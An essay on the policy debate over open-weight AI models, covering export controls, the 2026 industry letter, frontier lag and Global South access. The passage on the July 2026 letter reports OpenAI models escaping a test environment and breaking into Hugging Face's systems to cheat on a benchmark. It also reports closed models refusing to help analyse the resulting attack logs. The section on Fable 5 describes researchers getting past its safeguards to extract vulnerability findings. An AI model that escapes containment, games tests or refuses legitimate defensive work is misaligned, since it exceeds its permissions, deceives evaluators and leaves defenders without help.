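# The argument that open-weight models counter the concentration of frontier AI

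## What open weights are and how the argument runs

Open-weight AI models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify. Meta, Mistral and several Chinese developers have published such models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly keep theirs closed and sell access over the internet. Advocates make a political case for open weights as well as a commercial one. They argue that if a few companies control the most capable AI, those companies and the governments with authority over them decide who may use it, and that publishing weights weakens this control. They also argue that restrictions would shut out poorer countries and small users while doing little to stop a determined rival state. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made both arguments in an open letter of July 2024, and more than 270 companies and organisations signed a later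 version in the summer of 2026. Critics answer that nobody can undo publication, and that attackers and authoritarian governments can use the models as readily as anyone else.

### Weights, and what changes when a developer publishes them

A language model is a long series of mathematical operations. Training feeds it large quantities of data and gradually adjusts the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts. These numbers, called weights, together determine the model's output for a given input. They are also the valuable part of the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that a model's architecture and supporting code are often already public, or much easier to reverse-engineer than a new set of weights is to train.

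NTIA's *Background*, a chapter in a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes what happens when a developer releases a model's weights. Outsiders can adapt the model for much less than it would cost to train one from scratch. They can fine-tune it by training it further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected, or shrink it by storing the weights at lower precision. An adversary can use the same techniques to remove the safeguards. Users can also run the model on their own machines or rented ones, so a hospital or bank need not send its data to the developer. The developer can no longer see what users do and cannot take the weights back. The French company Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network that no single party controls.

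Zuckerberg and many others loosely call such models "open source". The Open Source Initiative's definition requires the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Meta's Llama models come with usage restrictions and do not meet that standard. The difference matters here because weights are enough to run and adapt a model, but rebuilding it or training its successor takes data, code and computing power that stay with the developer.

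### Whose power, and which restriction

"Concentration" covers two worries. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, treats them as separate priorities in its survey of the open-model debate. Some people want power spread more evenly within the AI industry, and others want the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries. A single release can help with one and hurt the other. When an American company publishes the weights of a strong model, it reduces the dominance of a few American firms but also gives China a model that takes far less compute to adapt than to train. Chinese releases in 2026 have offered American businesses an alternative to American labs, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Beijing deliberately uses open-weight distribution to expand the world's dependence on Chinese technology.

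AI nonproliferation, the name for policies meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, also covers several different measures. A government can restrict the sale of chips, the transfer of weights from one holder to another (for instance, to a data centre abroad), or the publication of weights. The Bureau's framework of January 2025 included the first two. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world. It did not restrict published weights and put no new limits on using a model over the internet. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, days before most exporters had to comply.

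NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the US government in 2024 not to restrict the publication of model weights yet, but to keep the option of doing so. China's commerce ministry has since taken a fairly similar approach. Its draft controls of October 2026 cover deploying restricted models abroad, but exempt online access and technology already in the public domain, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The last exemption is practical because developers lose control of weights once they are public, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so export controls have to work elsewhere.

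It follows that a person can want strict chip controls and still oppose any ban on open weights. The head of Anthropic does.

### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg published the letter alongside a new generation of Llama models. Meta presented the largest as the first open model to reach the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models at the time. Legislators in California and Washington were then considering bills that would have limited what Meta could release. TIME called the letter a deft political move as well as a philosophical treatise.

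Zuckerberg bases his argument on the history of Linux. In a passage that IT-Online reprinted, he recalls that in the early days of high-performance computing, the big technology companies each invested in a closed version of the Unix operating system, and it was hard to imagine software that advanced coming from anywhere else. Linux won users at first because developers could change its code and it cost less. Over time it also became more advanced and more secure. Zuckerberg expects AI to develop the same way.

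The analogy with open-source software is weak on funding. Open-source software is built mostly with time that engineers contribute. A volunteer can patch a line of Linux, but nobody can train a model's successor without a data centre. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, observes that training a model brings hardware and energy bills on a scale that volunteers never faced, and asks who will pay them.

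Zuckerberg then says that developers want to adapt models to their own tasks, using their own data. They do not want to depend on a supplier who can change the model or the terms, or cut them off. Many hold private data that they cannot send to someone else's servers, and all of them want to pay less.

In the letter, Zuckerberg is also open about Meta's own interest. Apple limits what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a cut of its revenue through the App Store, and he does not want to depend on another company's platform again. He thinks Meta loses little by giving Llama away. In the passages that Siegler quotes, he expects competition to stay so close that releasing any one model gives up no great advantage, and he recalls that Meta saved billions of dollars by releasing its server and data-centre designs. Meta, unlike OpenAI, was not in the business of selling access to models in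 2024.

Zuckerberg distinguishes two safety risks, accidental harm and deliberate misuse. He thinks open models reduce accidental harm because more people can inspect them. For misuse, he argues that governments and institutions with more compute can check bad actors with less compute, as long as everyone has models of a similar generation.

The last and boldest claim is about rival states. Closing models off, he writes, "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies", because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are not nearly secure enough to stop it from stealing weights. He concludes that a world of only closed models would most likely leave a few big companies and America's adversaries with the leading models, while startups, universities and small businesses missed out.

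Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal the technology and then proposes to give it to them for free. The strength of this objection depends on how easy theft is. If China can take any weights it likes, publishing them gives it nothing new and benefits everyone else a great deal. But publication would sacrifice a useful delay if better security could keep the weights out of Chinese hands for even a year. Zuckerberg treats poor security as a settled fact about the industry, though companies could spend money to improve it. Publication also gives the weights to every government and criminal group at once, rather than only to the one that steals them.

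### The argument in five premises

Taken apart, the case against concentration comes to this:

1. The owner of a closed model controls who can use it and on what terms.
2. Publishing the weights passes that control to whoever holds a copy.
3. Published models stay close to the frontier.
4. People outside the leading companies can, in practice, run and adapt them.
5. When many actors hold capable models, they can check one another.

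If all five are true, publishing the weights keeps a few companies and states from controlling advanced AI, and does so without making the world more dangerous.

The best evidence that owners of closed models control access comes from June 2026, two years after Zuckerberg wrote. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that on 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals the use of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew the models from everybody, and they stayed offline for nearly three weeks. No government could have done that to a model whose weights were already on thousands of hard drives. The episode also shows that control over a closed model belongs partly to the state its owner answers to. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights has control almost by definition, apart from whatever limits the licence sets on paper.

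The argument assumes that open-weight models are close to the frontier and that outsiders can run them. Either of these factual assumptions could be wrong. If open models trail far behind, releasing them spreads control over last year's AI but leaves control of the newest AI as concentrated as before. If few people have the hardware to run the models, a copy is of little use to most. CSET cautioned that many actors lack the data to fine-tune open models and the compute to use them at scale.

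The premise about mutual checks is harder to test because it depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. Miotti gives the example of a virus, which can kill within days, while getting a treatment to people can take years. In Zuckerberg's version, the good side wins because it has more compute, so his argument against concentrated models oddly depends on concentrated computing power. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that not all large actors are benevolent, and expected the most authoritarian states to use models like Llama to keep themselves in power.

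### The exclusion argument

Zuckerberg's remarks on espionage contain a different argument, the exclusion argument, which does not depend on the five premises. On this argument, controls fail against well-resourced rivals, who can steal weights, buy chips through intermediaries or train models themselves. Controls do bind countries and users who can do none of those things, so their main effect is to shut out weaker countries and users.

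Whether open weights counter concentration is a separate question from whether chip controls work. Even if published models lagged the frontier by five years, or hardly anyone outside the big labs could run one, chip controls might still fail to restrain China while restricting a university in Nairobi. Chip controls might also set China back severely even if open weights did everything their advocates hope for.

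The Bureau's framework is one target of the argument. Under it, companies in the United States and 18 favoured partners could generally obtain the most advanced chips without a licence. Most other countries received an allocation sized to let them develop models "short of the frontier", though operators that accepted security conditions could obtain more. In the same document, the Bureau cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau treated these purchases as the reason to require licences everywhere, while a critic sees them as proof that the strong get round controls and the rest have to wait for an allocation.

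The rule exempted published weights, so it would have limited what those countries could build far more than what they could download. An objection to chip controls is therefore not by itself an argument for or against publishing weights. Whether a control "fails" is also a matter of degree, since it can delay a rival without stopping it. Researchers in the Global South have developed their own version of the argument, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 turned the argument into a dispute over evidence.

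### The industry letter of July 2026

By mid-2026 the best-known open models were no longer Meta's. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the industry's campaign was set off by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was weighing action, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent any American ban or limit on open weights.

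The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Mistral, Palantir and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend. By 3 August, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the same text, had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX.

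Much of it repeats Zuckerberg's argument that customers should be able to keep their own data and avoid lock-in, and that relying on a few closed models concentrates the points of failure and leaves critical technology in a few hands. But the intended audience has changed. Zuckerberg wrote of people around the world, while the signatories write of factories, farms and main street businesses, and promise American leadership and sovereignty. Much of this change is because an argument for openness in general could sound, in Washington, like an argument for China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and the House Homeland Security Committee found in November that the United States has no open-weight alternative competitive on price and performance.

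The signatories also want each organisation to match the model to the job, using cheap specialised models for most tasks and frontier-scale ones for the few problems that need them. Open models could lag well behind the frontier and still serve that purpose. But the signatories also say defenders need capabilities comparable to attackers', which would require open models to stay close to the frontier. They concede "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They defend distillation as ordinary practice and ask Congress and the administration to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal remedies.

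That same month, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. The incident is a fair example of why defenders want models they control, but it is one case. Artzi draws a different lesson from it, that Hugging Face at least had a liable company to turn to.

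According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's site that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses at least, strengthen competition. He disagrees with the argument about mutual checks because he thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers, above all in biology. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the question. His larger fear is that power will become concentrated among states, with an authoritarian government pulling ahead and staying there. In his view, it does not matter whether such a government publishes its weights, and the remedy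 is to deny it chips and stop large-scale distillation.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, though it was moving towards narrower measures such as procurement bans.

### The objection from commercial interest

Many of the signatories stand to gain. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. Artzi suggests that Nvidia does even better when training and deployment are spread across many firms, none of them strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is hosting models. In 2024, giving Llama away cost Meta no sales of model access and put financial pressure on rivals that relied on such sales.

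The same charge applies equally to closed providers. Zuckerberg suggested in 2024 that they warn about open models because they sell access to their own, and Amodei has since had to answer the same accusation. But how a company makes its money doesn't always predict its position. Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models and signed anyway.

An argument can be sound even if the people making it stand to profit from it. A supplier can cut off a customer, for example, even if the person pointing this out sells chips. Artzi is scathing about the interests on every side but still counts less concentrated power and more privacy among the good reasons for open models. The signatories' interests matter more when they ask readers to take their word, as they do when they claim in the letter, without giving data, that openness strengthens defence.

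A company's motive for releasing weights also affects how long it continues. A company that releases them because doing so is profitable may stop when it no longer is. In July 2025, Zuckerberg warned that Meta would have to be selective about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025), although by August 2026 he was again arguing against concentrated control (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Copies already in circulation would remain if Meta stopped releasing weights, but nothing obliges the company to publish its next model.

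## Do published weights spread control over AI?

### Who can switch off a closed model

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to customers worldwide the next day. Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards,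 went back only to selected organisations.

The Next Web described the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than chips. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but complied.

Customers arguably lost little, since Anthropic's other models kept running and the company held that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what had alarmed the government. When the threat is a supplier who raises prices or changes the terms, competition among closed providers may already do what advocates want from open weights, because customers can move to a rival. It offers much less protection against a government, because the leading closed providers are American and answer to the same officials. Anthropic warned that the same standard, applied across the industry, would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. Customers also cannot predict the next order. Conner (2026)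 noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, which left unclear even which models it covers.

However, central control let Anthropic give every Fable user a new safeguard at once. While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's tests also showed that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. No developer could have forced such a classifier onto copies of a model already on other people's machines.

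### What a copy gives its holder

Someone who has a copy of a model can adapt it and keep using it after its maker withdraws it. Having a copy also gives them privacy, which matters more as models take on personal work. Meta points out that an agent that manages a person's schedule and drafts their replies needs deep access to their affairs, and an agent running on the person's own computer need not send that information elsewhere.

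Open models can also benefit people who never download one. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson compares them to generic medicines, which hold down the price of the branded product. He relies on the theory of contestable markets, in which even a dominant firm has to keep its prices modest if a competitor could easily enter the market.

A developer that publishes its weights still keeps its data and computing power, decides what to publish next, and writes the licence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, as open for restricted use only. Governments also keep some power. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, predicted that Washington would not need to ban Chinese open models, because agencies could issue enough vague warnings to deter every regulated business from using them (post reproduced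 in onusoz, 2026). A bank, for instance, would then have a working copy of a model but be afraid to use it.

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made the best-known version of this criticism in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They argued that even the most open AI systems depend on computing power, data and labour that a few large companies control, and on programming frameworks developed at Meta and Google. They added that outsiders who build on a company's open tools improve them for free and attract more developers to them. They concluded that openness does not disperse power by itself, and that companies invoke it to fend off regulation. In *Open-Access AI* (2024), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma also rejected the idea that open-weight models are a panacea for democratising AI.

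The criticism has held up only in part. The strongest open models now come from Chinese companies that train with far less compute than the leaders, whereas in 2023 it was natural to see open models as a sideline of American technology giants. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and, much more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored 148 on Epoch's capability index to GPT-5's 150. Nearly matching an existing frontier model evidently takes much less compute than building the first one, though how much of the saving comes from distillation is disputed. So more companies can build a near-frontier model than Widder and his co-authors' argument suggests.

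Published weights spread control over the use of AI much further than control over its development. Scott Alexander writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that he once feared anyone with an open model could become their own frontier lab, but that holders can only use a model, not improve it. Fine-tuning is a partial exception, but it doesn't produce the next generation of models. The pressure that open models put on prices also lasts only as long as someone keeps publishing them. Alderson warns that developers are already becoming less open. Alibaba increasingly offers models only through its own service, and Moonshot and Mistral have added restrictive licence terms.

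### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Up to October 2025, open-weight models took three months on average to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The figures behind an average like this vary a lot. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6, and it scored 158.2. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

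Other measures give longer lags. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity skills. In 2026, open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on benchmarks with private ones.

The most likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score faster than its ability. Private questions prevent most of this, so the longer figure is probably closer to the truth. That figure is also biased, however, because testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in method. Epoch tracks one overall score, while the comparison of public and private tests counts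 the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score threshold. Neither method is a good measure of performance on ordinary work. Large closed labs see more of what paying customers need, so open models may be further behind on that work than on any test.

How much a lag costs depends on how fast the frontier moves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. A model that is *m* months behind can therefore manage tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6):

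- 4 months behind: 2^1.11, or about 2.2
- 7 months behind: 2^1.94, or about 3.9
- 9 months behind: 2^2.5, or about 5.7

METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. By this arithmetic, an open model four months behind would handle tasks of about 12 and a half hours, and one seven months behind about 7 hours. The calculation assumes that open models follow the same curve and that a lag measured on an index or a cyber test carries over to task length. Both assumptions are guesses, but if they are roughly right, an open model that stays the same number of months behind will handle tasks a constant fraction as long as the best models can, while the difference in hours grows.

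All these figures measure the lag from when a closed model becomes available for others to test, and by then its developer has already had it for some time. Some systems never reach the public. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners, and Epoch's list includes a Google DeepMind mathematics system that is marked unreleased and has no score. The gap between what the best-placed company can use and what anyone can download is the measured lag plus the time the company kept its model to itself, which publishing older models' weights does not shorten.

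### Meta's record

A lag can also grow because a developer stops publishing its weights. Meta launched its open-weight Llama family in February 2023 (Fortune, 2026), and Zuckerberg made openness the company's cause in a 2024 letter. On 8 April 2026, the company introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but did not publish the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break with Llama, although Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models.

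*Life After Llama* reports that the decision worried developers who had built projects on Llama. The timing also complicates the argument for openness, because Meta withheld the weights of a model that put it back near the front. Epoch gives that model, Muse Spark, a score of 155, well above Kimi K2.6. Ball suspects that Chinese companies publish their weights partly because they are behind and few people would pay for their models. Meta's behaviour fits the same pattern, though a single case can't establish a motive.

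Meta changed course again on 10 August, when Zuckerberg promised in the company's essay *The Future is for Everyone* to resume releasing "some open source models soon". Meta immediately released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal agents and local coding that is well short of the frontier. It has 30 billion parameters and a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Verdict reports that Meta says it runs on a computer with a single consumer graphics chip. Meta also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). By 25 August, Meta's developer site already listed a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3.

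Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open models matter. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* reports Lane's view that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, however open those systems were. He wants support for open models that does not depend on corporate interests.

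### Whether free copies starve the frontier

Ball's more fundamental complaint is that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and in the end "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on things like data centres. He wrote this on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He had described the underlying economics three weeks earlier, while arguing against government delays to new models. Labs have only a few months after a release, he explained, before the model falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). A free model of nearly the same quality shortens that period.

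Ball expects that if open models dominate, the state may end up supplying AI as public infrastructure, which he calls "full AI communism". This would be an odd result for a policy meant to disperse power, because governments would become the only builders of frontier models.

Ball refined his claim after critics pressed him. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Ball accepts that open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones, but says they slow the advance of the frontier. Neil Chilson, one of the critics, replied that this leaves out how quickly people put AI to use and solve problems with it.

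In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) disputes the economic argument. Linux replicates many functions of Windows and macOS for free, yet it became the foundation of Android and much of the cloud industry, and revenue shifted to the products companies built on top of it. Stout also thinks Ball contradicts himself. If frontier models are as valuable as Ball believes, customers will keep paying for them, and if customers switch to free models, they have decided that the premium isn't worth it.

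The charge of contradiction is hasty, because a new model can be worth a great deal to its users and still fail to repay the company that trained it if a free rival arrives before the company has recovered its costs. Patents exist to deal with this problem. The question is how long a lead must last for the company to recover those costs. Zuckerberg writes in the Meta essay that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and the measured lags are all longer than two months. If he is right, frontier labs still have time to earn something. Ball's worry would become more serious if the lag shrank to a few weeks, which is also what advocates of open weights would most like to see.

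### Equal tools and unequal defence

In the same essay, Zuckerberg bases his case for safety on a balance of power, which he supports with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when the two sides often differ in skill and resources. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, they could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair flaws, and systems would become more secure than they are today.

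The lawyer example works because the two sides in a trial have similar tasks before a judge, so added skill on one side can offset added skill on the other. But access to the same model does not mean equal use of it. Zuckerberg plans to auction extra computing power to users, so a rich litigant could still pay for more legal work from the model than a poor one.

In cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaws and get the repairs installed. Defenders also have advantages, such as searching their own code before they release it, and cheap models help them use those advantages widely. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, and that local open models may be the only economical way to check for phishing or review logs on that scale. The signatories of the July letter (Microsoft, 2026) add that attackers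 can breach closed models too, and that such models may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

Zuckerberg, however, relies on defenders being better equipped than attackers. As in 2024, he expects them to have more computing power, and he now adds that they will sometimes have better models. He also proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. Giving defenders these advantages is sensible, but it implies that releasing a model to everyone at once is not enough to maintain security, at least in the near term.

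Biology is the hardest case for him because, as Miotti argued in 2024, a virus can spread faster than its treatment. Amodei, in his statement for Anthropic, adds that an attacker with a capable model might need only widely available materials. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines, as the best case for defence. Even if both sides have the same model, and it can design a vaccine as fast as a pathogen, people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and get it to everyone at risk.

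Zuckerberg admits there is little precedent. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. He would control physical materials rather than knowledge, speed up the approval of new treatments, and adjust the strategy if harmful examples begin to appear.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Publication makes it difficult to adjust later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, lists the fact that published weights cannot be recalled among the risks that current rules are not equipped to address. Anthropic could patch Fable in under three weeks. Moonshot can improve its next model, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

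Amodei still opposes a ban. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use open weights would not stop the people who plan attacks, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He prefers mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He also mentions research with the company AE Studio that may make open models safer. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argued that a ban would be a terrible idea but that developers of open models should still have a duty to reduce foreseeable risks. Neither says plainly what happens to an open model that fails a test. Alexander notes that Anthropic supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A strict test could then amount to a ban on the strongest open models.

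Alexander is neutral about open weights and doubts they can last, but he would not campaign against them now because he thinks a campaign would use up political goodwill and fail anyway. He puts the closed lead at about six months, which gives some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. He also thinks people resist preparing for disasters but react strongly once one begins. A wave of AI-assisted hacking might cost billions of dollars, but governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He expects a similar warning for bioterrorism, since AI should make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and most bioterrorists so far have killed nobody. He thinks supporters of open weights have a point about freedom, because open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user.

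He acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while one could still serve as a warning. A ban after the first attack would stop later releases, but the model that made the attack possible would still be in circulation, along with every other model published by then. Waiting is therefore safe only if none of those models can enable a catastrophe. An American ban also would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks the Chinese government might agree to a limited version, since China has as much to fear from an engineered pandemic as anyone else.

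## Open weights as access for the Global South

The argument that open-weight models counter concentration assumes that people outside the leading companies can run and adapt them. This assumption is hardest to meet in the Global South, the 130 or so mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where few organisations own the necessary chips. Developers and researchers there hope that open weights will lower costs and improve support for local languages. They also want models that no foreign supplier or government can switch off, and they want to take part in AI research and safety testing.

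### Cost and local languages

Tshilidzi Marwala, an engineer, made the economic case for open models in United Nations University's *Open-source AI and the Choice Before Us* in June 2026. He argues that a health ministry or a startup with little money can adapt an open model to local conditions and use it without paying recurring licence fees. Marwala wants countries to move from using AI to developing it, and regards open models as one of the few ways to lower the cost of entry.

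Large developers have shown little interest in most African languages. According to ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, the continent has more than 2,000 languages, and a 2025 review found that language models meaningfully support only about 42 of them. Fine-tuning on local text can help. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (2024) describes how Masakhane, a collective of African language researchers, shares datasets and models for this work. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, who wrote the paper, think such projects fill gaps that big companies ignore but cannot replace large-scale investment.

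However, open weights cannot close a gap that exists because nobody built the data, tests or tokenizers for these languages. (A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces that a model processes.) ICTworks makes this argument about imported computing power, and it also applies to weights.

Digital Watch's *Open Forum #67 Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa's Digital Economy* covers a session that discussed two organisations already using open-source AI. Digital Green sends farmers information by text message, and Jacaranda Health runs a maternal care platform. These examples suggest that local organisations can use such models. Data showing better harvests or fewer complications in childbirth would be stronger evidence, as would a comparison with a cheap closed model doing the same job.

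Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) that further training on local data does little to alter a model's basic values, because it is very hard to change what a model has learned to treat as wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that attackers can easily strip safeguards from open models. But removing a refusal is easier than teaching a model another culture's outlook, which requires collecting or writing a great many examples. They may be right that a model's cultural outlook is hard to change, even if they overstate how fixed its judgements are.

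### Who holds the off switch

ICTworks states the sovereignty claim bluntly: "There is no kill switch because there is no switch." It recommends small models adapted to one task and run on phones people already own, without a foreign server or cloud account. The fear that access could be cut off from abroad is hard to dismiss after Washington's order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

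The claim is much weaker for a model on rented hardware. Hilda Barasa, a policy adviser in Kenya cited by iAfrica, says several open-source African AI projects receive grants from Meta and run on Google Cloud. If Google closed such a project's account, the project would keep the weights but would have to find another host. A customer of a closed model would have no weights to move if the provider withdrew it.

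### Research and safety testing

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, uses this difference to argue in *谭谈："中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* that open weights let many more research groups and governments check models for dangers.

Developers test multilingual models mostly in English. A Brookings essay from February 2025 suggests that teams of African evaluators could look for failures and dangerous uses in other languages. They could do some of this on a closed model over the internet, but only if the owner lets them. Sienka Dounia, an African AI alignment researcher, told the essay's author that requests for access to models meet with scepticism.

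People can also participate while a model is being built. In Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026), the journalist Karen Hao describes the BigScience project, in which more than a thousand researchers from 70 countries built an open multilingual model and shared in governing the work. People who download a finished model from Meta or DeepSeek have no say in how it is developed. At the same event, Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute in India warned that openness may turn Global South countries into test beds for models from elsewhere. Her concern applies more to a team that sends free error reports to a foreign company than to a research team that chooses its own tests and publishes the findings.

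### Who has the chips

The Brookings essay gives figures for data scientists on Zindi, a large network of African AI talent. Only 1% have graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, on their own premises. Another 4% pay for GPUs in the cloud, and 95% have neither. *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) is the source of these figures, which are based on usage data from 11,000 Zindi members. The 95% includes people who use GPUs through Google Colab, a free service with restrictions, as well as people with only an ordinary laptop. Most of those who pay for cloud GPUs can afford about $1,000 a month.

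Zindi's members are not a random sample of Africa's AI developers, so the data don't fully support the post's title. Both writers also had a stake in the subject, since Lee founded Zindi and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes shared GPUs in Africa. The figures are also more relevant to training models than to running them, which can take much less computing power. Tsado and Lee estimate that a startup in a G7 country can revise a model in training every 30 minutes, while an African one may wait up to six days.

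The hardware needed to run a model depends mainly on the model's size. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer generally has to keep all the weights in memory. At 8 bits, each weight takes one byte, so the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek's R1 take 671 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 GB, so R1 needs at least nine of them. Storing the weights at 4 bits halves the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality.

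Renting an H100 in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, against a global average of $7.32, according to Sarah Rees, whose company tracks GPU prices. Rees told allAfrica that limited supply and high energy costs explain the difference. At the African price, the sums come out like this:

| Number of weights | Bits per weight | Memory | Minimum hardware | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
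| 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | A laptop | None |
| 671 billion | 8 | 671 GB | Nine 80 GB chips | $122 |
| 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB (1,400 GB) | Eighteen 80 GB chips | $244 |

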